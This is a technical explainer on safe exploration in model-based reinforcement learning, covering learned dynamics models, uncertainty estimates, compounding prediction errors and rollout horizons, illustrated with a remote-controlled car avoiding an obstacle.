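# Safe exploration with learned dynamics models when data is scarce

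## Learning a machine's dynamics while operating it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical reward to measure success. A model-based system also learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do next. This approach attracts engineers who work with robots, vehicles and industrial plant because trials on a physical machine are slow and wear out parts. Early on, however, the system has little data, so its predictions are often wrong, and acting on them can damage the machine or whatever is near it. Attempts to prevent this are usually called safe exploration, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process.

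### A car, a goal and an obstacle

For example, a remote-controlled car on a workshop floor has to reach a goal behind a concrete block without touching the block. Its *state* is a list of numbers giving its position, heading, speed and rate of turn at one instant. A computer sends the car an *action* ten times a second, with one number for the steering and one for the throttle. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the current state and action produce the next state. This rule depends on the tyres, motor and floor, and nobody has written it down. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting line until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. The computer can choose actions with a *policy*, a fixed rule that assigns an action to every state, or with a *planner*, which repeatedly compares possible sequences of actions while the car is moving.

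Together with a reward for each step, these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the field's standard formal setting. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner the usual aim of finding the policy with the largest expected return. The return is the sum $R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots$ of the rewards in successive steps, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

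*Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) describes a physical experiment similar to this example. A small F1/Tenth racing car first learned in simulation to reach a goal without hitting the walls. It then continued training on a real floor, where it also had to avoid a hazard. The baseline methods ran for ten minutes on the hardware.

### The loop

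The computer first drives the machine with random commands for a few seconds, recording the state, the action and the next state every tenth of a second. It then uses these records to fit a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Model-based reinforcement learning with neural network dynamics* (Nagabandi and Kahn, 2017) and *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) both train the model to predict the change in state, then add that change to the current state to get the next one.

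The planner then uses the model to search for good actions. Feeding the model's predictions back into it, step after step, produces a *rollout*, or simulated trajectory. Nagabandi and Kahn's planner generates random action sequences, rolls out each one, adds up the predicted rewards and keeps the best sequence. The robot carries out only the first action, then the planner starts again from the state the robot actually reached. Engineers call this scheme model predictive control, and the constant replanning makes up for part of the model's error. On a simulated two-legged runner known as the half-cheetah, Nagabandi and Kahn got poor results with a short planning horizon, possibly because the planner acted greedily, and with a long one, because errors grow along a rollout.

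Other methods use the rollouts to improve a policy before the machine moves. PILCO, the method of Deisenroth and colleagues, calculates how the predicted long-term outcome changes with each policy parameter, adjusts the parameters until that outcome stops improving, and then runs the policy on the machine. Dyna-style methods, such as that of Eisele and colleagues, use the model as a simulator and run an ordinary trial-and-error algorithm in it.

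In every variant, the car then drives, the computer adds the records from the drive to the old ones and refits the model, and the cycle repeats. The new data come from where the latest plan took the car, which tends to be where data are useful for the next plan. This makes up for a poor start. In Nagabandi and Kahn's experiments, runs with few initial random trajectories did worse at first but still reached a high final level of performance.

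### Why the loop suits hardware

The main argument for learning a model is that it needs little real operation. PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pole on a real cart from a total of 17.5 seconds of experience. Nagabandi and Kahn used 17 minutes of random data to make a six-legged robot, 10 cm long, follow paths at speed. In simulation, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, needed 8 and 125 times fewer samples on the half-cheetah than two widely used model-free algorithms, which learn to act without learning to predict. Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision at Speed*, learned the dynamics of an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator from scratch by operating it, with no demonstrations and no simulator. After 20 minutes, the excavator tracked paths about as accurately as earlier learned controllers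 had after 100 to 150 minutes of data.

The size of the advantage depends on the comparison. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) gives 100,000 transitions as the smallest model-free budget known to its authors for a real robot that must learn to reach any goal it is given. At ten transitions a second, that is almost three hours. But *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites work by Smith and colleagues in which a real four-legged robot learned a single task, walking forward, in 20 minutes without a model. The saving also looks more modest where people already help the robot. *WorldSample* (2026) adds a learned predictor to a set-up with human demonstrations and interventions, and reports 95% success with 50% fewer real steps on an insertion task and 33% fewer on a sorting task.

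A second advantage of a model is that it contains no reward. If someone moves the goal to the other end of the workshop, the car's tyres behave as before, so the same model still works. The disadvantage is lower final performance. Nagabandi and Kahn's controller ended up performing well below a good model-free learner with thousands of times more experience, although Chua and colleagues later closed that gap on several simulated tasks by accounting for the model's uncertainty.

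### Gaussian processes and ensembles

Many different dynamics can fit a handful of records. Deisenroth and colleagues point out that if the computer picks one function that fits them, its long-range predictions soon leave the range of the data and become essentially arbitrary, and nothing in the output shows this. The remedy is a model that includes a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. Two kinds of such model dominate this literature.

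A *Gaussian process* rests on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, each a state together with an action, a common measure of similarity is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the overall size of the variation, and the length-scale $\ell_i$ sets how far the $i$-th input can move before the outcomes stop resembling each other. The prediction at a new input is a weighted combination of the recorded outcomes. Its uncertainty is small near the data and returns to its value before learning at inputs far from all data. If the car has never exceeded 1 m/s and the length-scale for speed is 0.3 m/s, a query at 3 m/s lies almost seven length-scales outside the records. The similarity factor is then below one in a billion, so the records provide practically no information about the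 outcome. PILCO's average prediction in such a region is that the state does not change. This is impossible for a moving car, which would have to keep its speed and stay where it is, so the prediction is usable only because its uncertainty is large.

An *ensemble* achieves something similar more crudely. Chua and colleagues train five neural networks, each on its own random resample of the records. Training makes the networks agree near the data, but nothing constrains them to agree far away, so their disagreement measures the uncertainty that comes from lack of data (*epistemic* uncertainty). Each network also outputs a spread for the randomness in the system, such as sensor noise or an uneven floor, which more data would not remove (*aleatoric* uncertainty). In one version of their planner, each simulated trajectory uses the same network throughout, so the trajectories spread apart where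 the networks differ.

Gaussian processes learn quickly from little data, but they work poorly with many dimensions and with abrupt changes, such as when a wheel hits a kerb. Neural networks can represent abrupt changes but tend to overfit when data is scarce, so practitioners train several.

### The first rounds

Sending a machine random commands at the start of learning is hazardous. Deisenroth and colleagues simulated a robotic unicycle that learned to balance in about 20 trials. In the first five, it received random commands and quickly hit the ground.

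Random commands seldom bring a machine near its goal, so the early data include few records of the states there. Once planning begins, the search for reward leads into those states. Deisenroth and colleagues tested the effect of the model's uncertainty on the simulated cart and pole. Learning succeeded in 94.52% of cases with the full Gaussian process, but never when they kept its average prediction and discarded the uncertainty. Without it, the predicted trajectories wandered off arbitrarily and gave the search no direction in which to improve. In simulation this error only prevented learning, but it could make a real car hit a concrete block in front of it.

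Early plans can be incautious even when the planner accounts for its model's uncertainty. PILCO's penalty for distance from the target levels off far away, so when the average prediction is far from the target, the policy favours uncertain predictions, which are more likely to overlap the target. This draws it towards poorly modelled states, which helps learning by producing data where they are missing. Adding a penalty for collisions reverses the effect, because an uncertain prediction near an obstacle overlaps the obstacle. Deisenroth and colleagues observed that early policies then kept well clear of obstacles and never collided, even during training, but they did not prove that this would always happen.

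### Two meanings of an unsafe trajectory

A rollout can show the car crashing, or doing something no car could do, without damaging the real car. A predicted crash is even useful. For example, Eisele and colleagues train a safety filter, which corrects dangerous actions before they reach the motors, entirely on rollouts in which failures may occur.

The harmful case is when the model's rollout passes safely round the block but the real car hits it. Suppose that during the slow initial driving, full steering lock always turned the car in a circle of radius 0.5 m. A neural network trained only on this data may well predict the same circle at 3 m/s. Driving a circle of radius $R$ at speed $v$ takes a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$, here 18 m/s², but rubber tyres on a workshop floor can supply perhaps 10 m/s². The planner ranks this physically impossible swerve first because the model predicts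 that it is quick and clears the block, and the real car then slides wide and hits the block. Skidding is a realistic source of such errors. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* reports that skidding caused a larger gap between simple predicted motion and actual motion for a simulated car than for a simpler point-shaped robot.

An impossible rollout does harm only when the planner selects it and the machine acts on it. The opposite error, predicting a crash where the path is clear, doesn't damage the machine, but it can last a long time because a machine that avoids a place collects no data there to correct the model.

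### Reward, cost and budget

One could discourage crashes by subtracting points from the reward, but then a fast enough run might be worth a crash. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two apart. Each step has a reward $r$ and, separately, a cost $c$, and a budget $d$ limits the expected total cost of an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

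The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, $p$ for the true dynamics and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over many episodes. Suppose the episode ends when the car hits the block, and let $c$ be 1 at that step and 0 at all others. The expected total cost is then the probability of a crash, so $d=0.01$ permits one crash in a hundred episodes. If the episode instead continues after contact and $c$ counts every step of scraping, the constraint also allows a rare long scrape among many clean drives, because it limits only the average.

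When the dynamics are known, this problem can be solved efficiently with linear programming. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) cites Altman's 1999 work for this method. Early in learning, however, the dynamics are not yet known. The computer can evaluate the average only under its model, so a policy may stay within the budget in every simulated rollout and exceed it when the car actually drives. The formula also doesn't specify whether the budget applies only to the final policy or to every policy the car tries while learning, and definitions of safety differ on this point.

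### Where the term comes from

Control engineers worked on the underlying problem for decades before it was called "safe exploration". In dual control, for example, a controller deliberately probes a system to estimate its unknown parameters. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) describes work at Siemens on letting a learner explore a gas turbine's settings without damaging it. In the paper's simplified simulation, more fuel gave more power but also stronger "humming" in the combustion chamber, and many states that looked harmless by their present reward already led inevitably to damage. Ordinary exploration chooses actions at random, so it always has some chance of reaching one of these states.

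Moldovan and Abbeel objected that this earlier method judged safety by the best estimate of the dynamics and ignored the estimate's uncertainty. They also noted that the usual guarantees for exploration assume every state can be reached from every other, which is not true of a machine that can break. By contrast, they described a novice helicopter pilot who lifts off a little, sets down again and repeats this a few times, going only slightly higher over successive attempts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) included safety constraints both during and after learning.

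Amodei and colleagues brought safe exploration to a wider audience by including it among the research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where they called it arguably the most studied of them. They granted that a hard-coded rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, works when the designers know all of the few possible failures. But they doubted that anyone could list every failure in advance for a system that runs a power grid. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites them for the problem and describes it in terms of the learned model. The learner must satisfy its constraints despite uncertainty about the dynamics, while also visiting the uncertain regions, where the informative data are.

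## How one-step errors grow along a predicted trajectory

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so a small early error affects every later prediction. The model adds a new error at each step, and the dynamics may enlarge existing errors. Researchers call this growth *compounding error*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) cites it as a reason a model that is accurate over one step can still fail over many.

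### Deriving the bound

Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat f$ the learned model. The real system and the rollout start in the same state and receive the same actions. After $k$ steps the real state is $s_k$, the predicted state is $\hat s_k$, and the distance between them is $e_k=\|\hat s_k-s_k\|$. The derivation needs a limit on the model's one-step error and a limit on how far the true dynamics can stretch a difference between two states:

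$$\|\hat f(s,a)-f(s,a)\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|f(s,a)-f(s',a)\|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. If $L=1.2$, two states a centimetre apart are at most 1.2 cm apart one step later.

The proof given by Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, brings in a third state, the one the real system would have reached from the *predicted* state. This splits the new error into two parts:

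$$e_{k+1}\le\underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(\hat s_k,a_k)\|}_{\text{new error, at most }\varepsilon}+\underbrace{\|f(\hat s_k,a_k)-f(s_k,a_k)\|}_{\text{old error, stretched: at most }L e_k}.$$

Since $e_0=0$, it follows that $e_1\le\varepsilon$, $e_2\le\varepsilon+L\varepsilon$, $e_3\le\varepsilon+L\varepsilon+L^2\varepsilon$, and in general

$$e_k\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1}).$$

The sum equals $k$ when $L=1$ and $(L^k-1)/(L-1)$ otherwise. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the bound comes to:

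| Steps | $L=0.8$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| 20 | 0.049 | 0.200 | 1.867 |

For the workshop car, 20 steps are two seconds of driving. When $L=1.2$, a model whose error is at most 1 cm per step could misplace the car by 1.87 m over that time, which is enough to put it on the wrong side of the block. When $L=0.8$, earlier errors shrink at every step, so the total stays below 5 cm however long the rollout is, even though each step adds a new error.

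A better model helps less when $L$ is above 1. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the bound, but with $L=1.2$ the bound doubles again in about four steps, so the rollout stays within a given error for only about four more steps. With $L=1$, halving $\varepsilon$ would double the rollout's usable length.

### What the bound assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the error bound $\varepsilon$ holds at every state and action the rollout visits. An engineer can measure the one-step error only on recorded transitions, and early in learning the planner's rollouts soon move outside the recorded data. For example, the impossible swerve at 3 m/s needed about 8 m/s² more sideways acceleration than the tyres could supply, so after one tenth of a second the predicted velocity was wrong by about 0.8 m/s. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 measured on the slow laps therefore does not bound the error in this rollout.

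*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) reaches the same formula by a different split, with $L$ describing the learned model instead of the true dynamics. The proof then uses the one-step error only at states the real system passes through. This version is useful in practice because engineers can examine the learned model but not the true dynamics. The difficulty remains, though, because a real car carrying out an untried plan also passes through states with no records.

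The bound also assumes that the starting state is exact. An initial error $e_0$ adds $L^k e_0$ to the bound, so with $L=1.2$, a sensor error is multiplied by about 38 after 20 steps. The bound also requires a finite $L$. When the car passes close to the block, a difference of one millimetre can determine whether it drives on or stops abruptly, so no moderate $L$ covers both outcomes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists such abrupt changes as one reason long rollouts are brittle in tasks with a lot of contact.

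$L$ is seldom known, even where it exists. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) points out that theoretical analyses of robot policies usually assume such constants without measuring them and treat them as the same everywhere, although the effect of an error may depend strongly on the state and the geometry of the task.

### How errors grew in experiments

The bound describes the worst case. To find out what happens in practice, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on systems whose stability they could set themselves. The simplest was a linear system with three state variables and one action,

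$$s_{t+1}=A s_t+B a_t+\omega_t,$$

with random actions between −1 and 1 and a small random disturbance $\omega_t$. The three-by-three matrix $A$ has one number, $\rho$, in every place on its diagonal, zeros below the diagonal and random numbers between −1 and 1 above it. The number $\rho$ is the system's *pole*. If its size is below 1, the influence of an old state eventually dies away, and if it is above 1, that influence grows without limit. For each value of $\rho$ they trained on 100 trajectories and tested on another 100, recording the squared prediction error at every step.

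When the poles were well inside the stable range, the error soon levelled off. The exact value of the pole hardly mattered below about 0.25. Accuracy worsened quickly as the pole approached 1, and beyond 1 the errors diverged so fast that the researchers could not sensibly compute or plot them. More random disturbance raised the general level of error without making it grow faster, as did a larger state of up to 81 variables, provided that the dynamics stayed comparable.

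These results agree with the bound in outline, but $L$ is the most that one step can stretch a difference, while the pole determines what happens in the long run. With $\rho=0.5$ and the three numbers above the diagonal set to 1, the largest value the experiment allowed, $L$ is 2.5 if distance means the largest difference in any one variable. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound on the error after 20 steps is then about 600,000. Applying the matrix step by step gives a worst-case error of 0.18 for any number of steps, so a huge bound doesn't show that a rollout is bad.

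Lambert and his co-authors repeated the test on three simulated robots: a cart balancing a pole, a jointed arm reaching for a target (the "reacher") and a quadrotor (a small four-rotor helicopter). They generated the data using controllers with random settings, again with 100 trajectories for training and 100 for testing. The size and shape of the error curves differed considerably between robots. No type of network was the most accurate on all three, so a model that predicts well on one robot may be a poor choice for another.

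On many of the simulated systems, the error grew for a while and then levelled off, but Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the predictions were already useless for control by then. If a system and its predictions both stay within a limited region, the error cannot exceed the size of that region, even when the predictions contain no information. On the linear system, always predicting zero worked about as well as using the neural network.

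Most of these tests also supplied the network with the actions the controller had actually taken. When the researchers instead recomputed each action from the predicted state, as happens when a policy runs inside a model, prediction errors on the robots rose roughly tenfold. An error in the predicted state causes an error in the action, which makes the next predicted state less accurate still. The bound omits this effect because it assumes both trajectories receive the same actions.

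### Does more data help?

On the linear system, adding training data beyond the first few trajectories made little difference, and ten trajectories were about as good as a hundred. This seems to contradict the idea that scarce data is the problem.

The design of the experiment explains much of this. The researchers drew new values for $A$ and $B$ for every trajectory and kept only the pole fixed. A network could learn how such systems behave on average, but it could not learn the particular system in the next test from any amount of training data. Removing the influence of the actions reduced the error about a hundredfold, so the random $B$ alone accounted for a large part of it. When most of the error comes from something that cannot be learned, ten trajectories may well be enough to learn the rest.

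The training and test trajectories also came from the same random procedure. When a car learns while driving, however, every improvement in its policy takes it to states that its earlier policies seldom visited. Lambert and colleagues say that they did not study how the amount and distribution of data change during learning. Their result shows that a few trajectories can suffice for a simple system when the test resembles the training, but not that a few are enough to try out a new plan.

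Data mattered more in studies that changed the policy. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained models on data from one policy and tested them on others. The error rose as the tested policy moved away from the original one, but more slowly when the model had more data. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) followed models through whole training runs on simulated robots. The error averaged over all past policies was low, but the error for the current policy, the only one used in the rollouts, was higher. Training the model for longer on the same data did not noticeably help.

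*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports the closest match to the early phase. Models trained on random actions gave stable rollouts when the test actions were also random, but their errors exploded when the actions came from a more skilled policy. A learner makes the same change when it goes from random commands to planning. The errors exploded in 16 of 18 test conditions, and sooner where the data covered a narrower range of behaviour. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, prevented the explosions by keeping the predicted states to a reasonable size. Such predictions can still be wrong, as the zero "model" shows.

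### Short rollouts from real states

The simplest remedy is to end each rollout before the error has grown. In 2019, Janner and his colleagues made this practical with an algorithm called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It picks a random state from the machine's records, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps, stores the result, and repeats from another recorded state. Each new start resets the error to zero. The algorithm trains the policy on many short rollouts from states throughout the records instead of a few long ones from the initial state.

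The analysis behind MBPO shows when this is worth doing. Let $\eta$ be the policy's real return and $\eta^{\text{branch}}$ its return in the branched rollouts. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ measure how much the current policy differs from the one that gathered the data, and $\varepsilon_{m'}$ the model's error under the current policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the theorem simplifies to

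$$\eta\ \ge\ \eta^{\text{branch}}-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+k\,\varepsilon_{m'}\Big].$$

A longer rollout reduces the first term in the bracket, because the outcome depends less on the old policy, and increases the second, because model errors add up. Extending a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps improves the guarantee only if $\varepsilon_{m'}<\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon_\pi=0.1$ and $\varepsilon_{m'}=0.09$, the best length is 11 steps. If $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is 0.2, as it might be early in learning, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues found that the best length was zero for every model when they relied only on the error measured on old data. They could justify using the model only by measuring how accurate it remained under new policies.

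In simulation, the method needed 300,000 steps on a four-legged robot to reach the performance that a leading model-free algorithm reached after 3 million. On a one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from one step to 15 as learning went on, but using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results even though they were accurate enough to use, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

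The drawback is that the rollouts stay close to what the machine has already done. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), which builds on MBPO, points out that the same records determine both where the model is accurate and where the rollouts begin. Its method adapts the rollouts to the model's estimated uncertainty because accuracy varies from one state to another. Rewards after the last predicted step have to be estimated separately, usually with a *value function*, which is a learned estimate of the total reward still to come from a given state.

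### Predicting several steps at once

Another remedy is to call the model less often. A multi-step or chunk-wise model takes the current state and a sequence of actions, known as a chunk, and predicts either the final state or every state along the way. Within a chunk, the model never takes its own predictions as input.

A model that predicts ten steps at once must still learn their accumulated effect, so the difficulty remains. If its error over a ten-step chunk is $\varepsilon_{10}$, its error after two chunks is at most $\varepsilon_{10}(1+L^{10})$. With $L=1.2$, this bound is lower than the one-step model's twenty-step bound of 1.87 only if $\varepsilon_{10}$ is below 0.26, which is the one-step model's bound after ten steps. A chunk-wise model is therefore better only if it predicts ten steps ahead more accurately than a one-step model applied ten times.

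Given enough data, a chunk-wise model, which predicts several steps at once, can have lower error along a trajectory than a one-step model. Song and his co-authors trained such a model together with a policy that outputs chunks of actions, and tested them on 19 tasks with a simulated humanoid. The one-step model's error grew much faster along the rollout, and the chunk-wise models had lower error throughout. But their error also grew with the length of the chunk. Performance was best with chunks of two and four steps and declined at five. The policy, trained in simulation, also kept a real four-legged robot standing on two legs for 20 seconds in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for a model-free method. We can conclude little from this about the value of chunks on hardware, because each method had only ten trials and the comparison did not include a one-step model.

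Models that predict longer chunks need much more data. The car's state has five numbers and its action two, so a one-step model has seven inputs, while a model for ten-step chunks has 25 and needs records that cover the many possible sequences of steering and throttle. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) used chunks to make rollouts of more than 100 steps possible, with datasets of up to 100 million transitions. At ten transitions a second, the car would have to drive nonstop for almost four months to record that many. The method also considers only chunks that resemble recorded behaviour, partly because it is hard to estimate how uncertain a chunk-wise model is. This difficulty is a drawback for safe exploration, which depends on such estimates.

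An older approach trains a separate model for each number of steps ahead. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these models as considerably harder to learn than a single model. That paper and other recent work use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, to produce a whole trajectory at once. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports smaller compounding errors for a diffusion model than for one-step models on recorded datasets.

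A machine that predicts in chunks can still act one step at a time. If it carries out a whole chunk before looking again, it cannot react to a skid partway through. Song and colleagues avoid this by having the machine carry out only the first action of each chunk before computing a new chunk.

### Dangers beyond the horizon

Short rollouts are more accurate than long ones, but a short rollout without a crash does not prove that the machine is safe. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a robot in a grid that contains vats of acid. The robot looks two squares ahead, which is enough to avoid a vat next to its path. It is not enough to detect that a conveyor belt ends in another vat, and once the robot is on the belt, it can no longer avoid the acid. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a learned model's rollout can likewise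 be short and useful while the dangerous consequence lies beyond its reliable range.

Suppose the workshop car is heading for the block at 3 m/s with no room to steer round it, and its brakes slow it by 2 m/s each second. It needs 1.5 seconds and 2.25 m to stop. A planner that predicts five steps (half a second) ahead first detects a collision when the block is 1.5 m away. Full braking then seems safe, because the car would cover only 1.25 m in the next half second. The real car hits the block at 1.7 m/s, just after the rollout ends. A more accurate dynamics model would not have helped, because the model made no error.

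Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it is still safe but every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation. They assume that the violation always follows within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$. A planner with a perfect model that looks at least that far ahead can recognise such states in time. In the braking car example, the car takes 15 steps to stop, so looking 15 steps ahead is enough. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough penalty for violations keeps the policy safe even with an imperfect model. The main condition is that the model outputs a set of possible next states that always contains the true one.

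In practice $H^*$ is unknown. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps on four simulated robots and found that 10 worked slightly better. Their method still had some violations, but far fewer than the model-free methods they compared it with. In most of these tasks a violation meant falling over, which happens soon after a robot loses its balance. A motor that overheats over two minutes would need a horizon of 1,200 steps at 10 steps per second, far more than any of the learned models described here could predict reliably.

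A horizon longer than necessary brings little further benefit. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) tested different look-ahead lengths in a simple simulated world and found that, once the look-ahead was sufficient, extending it did not reduce catastrophes much further but kept increasing the computation. With a poor model, extra steps also add error. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1.2$, the error can reach 0.72 m over the car's 15 steps, so the planner would have to stay at least that far from the block to be sure of missing it. Driving more slowly shortens the horizon needed, which reduces both computation and error. At 1 m/s the car stops within five steps, or 25 cm, and with the same $\varepsilon$ and $L$ the error over those steps can reach only 7 cm.

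## Prediction where there is no data

A limit $\varepsilon$ on a model's one-step error has to hold at every state a rollout visits, including states the machine has never been in. The records don't determine what the model should predict in those states. Suppose the workshop car has driven with full steering lock at three speeds while the computer recorded its rate of turn in radians per second. Two rules fit the records exactly. Under rule A, the rate of turn is always twice the speed $v$, so the car drives a circle of radius 0.5 m at any speed. Rule B is the same until the sideways acceleration reaches the tyres' limit of 10 m/s². Above that speed, the rate of turn is $10/v$.

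| Speed (m/s) | Recorded | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | none | 6.0 | 3.3 |

At 3 m/s, the circle has a radius of 0.5 m under rule A and 0.9 m under rule B. Tests at the recorded speeds cannot distinguish the rules, because both have zero error there. A single fitted model still outputs one radius for 3 m/s, which depends on the type of function the programmer chose and on details of the training, both unrelated to the tyres.

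*Model bias* is the error in a plan that comes from treating one fitted model as the true dynamics. Deisenroth and colleagues point out that control engineers have long used models this way and call it "certainty equivalence". In *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019) add that the bias can push the learner towards a poor solution so persistently that learning stops.

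### Ice and wind

Suppose the floor has an icy patch the car has never driven on and a strip it has crossed a thousand times, where wind gusts in from an open door. The computer cannot predict the car's exact path in either place. The ice's grip is fixed, so a single braking test would measure it. The gusts change from one pass to the next, so the computer cannot predict the next one even with records of a thousand passes.

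To define the two kinds of uncertainty exactly, let $D$ be the records, $f$ a dynamics function that is plausible given those records, and $s'$ the next state. For each number in the state, the variance of the prediction splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s'\mid s,a,D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(s'\mid s,a,f)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[s'\mid s,a,f]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

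Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that would remain if we knew the true $f$. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the average predictions of the plausible functions differ from one another.

Suppose the gusts push the car sideways with a standard deviation of 10 cm. After a thousand passes, the computer can estimate the average push to within about 0.3 cm, but the next push will still typically differ from that average by about 10 cm. On the ice, suppose the braking distance from 1 m/s is either 0.25 m or 2.25 m, with equal probability. The standard deviation is 1 m, but it drops to almost nothing after one stop. The car must therefore always leave a margin for the wind, but it can shrink its margin for the ice, though only by collecting data there.

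The two kinds of error also add up differently along a rollout. Gusts are roughly independent, so their effects partly cancel, and twenty sideways errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm each add up to a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm. An unknown grip pushes every prediction off in the same direction, so twenty errors of that size add up to 20 cm. A planner that treats missing knowledge as random noise will therefore underestimate how far off course the car may end up.

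### The variance of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process gives the epistemic part directly. Let $y$ be the list of recorded outcomes, $K$ the table of similarities between every pair of recorded inputs, $k_*$ the list of similarities between the records and a new input $z_*$, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the noise. With a prior average of zero, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu(z_*)=k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(z_*)=k(z_*,z_*)-k_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_w^2I)^{-1}k_* .$$

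The variance starts at its prior value $k(z_*,z_*)=\sigma_f^2$, and the records subtract from it. Far from all records, every entry of $k_*$ is close to zero, so there is nothing to subtract and the variance is back at $\sigma_f^2$. A single record with outcome 1 is enough to show this, with $\sigma_f=1$ and $\sigma_w=0.1$:

| Distance from the record, in length-scales | Prediction | Standard deviation |
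|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Noise in the next outcome adds a separate variance, $\sigma_w^2$. *PIPPS* (2019), which builds on PILCO, makes the same distinction and warns that the noise level the model learns may not match the sensors' real noise.

The formula for the variance does not include the outcomes $y$. The variance depends only on where the records lie and on the settings of the similarity function, which the computer usually has to choose using the same few records. Deisenroth and colleagues choose the settings that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The slow laps lie on a straight line, so this method favours a long length-scale. With the length-scale of 0.3 m/s assumed earlier, the slow laps leave the uncertainty at 3 m/s unchanged. If the computer chooses 3 m/s instead, a single record at 1 m/s reduces the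 standard deviation at 3 m/s to 60% of its prior value, and further slow laps reduce it more, although they contain no information about skidding.

Variables missing from the input cause a similar failure. An engineer might leave out the car's position because the floor looks the same everywhere. Driving over the ice at 1 m/s then gives the model the same input as driving at 1 m/s on the floor where the data was collected, so the model's variance is small.

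### Calibration

Safety arguments need the stated uncertainty to cover the true error. A model is *calibrated* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f_j(z)-\mu_j(z)|\le\beta\,\sigma_j(z)\quad\text{for all inputs } z \text{ and all state variables } j.$$

Here $f_j$ is the true dynamics of the $j$-th state variable, and $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations in the error bound. For Gaussian processes, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a known result that supplies a suitable value after $n$ episodes of $T$ steps:

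$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{nT}+1+\ln(d_x/\delta)\big)}.$$

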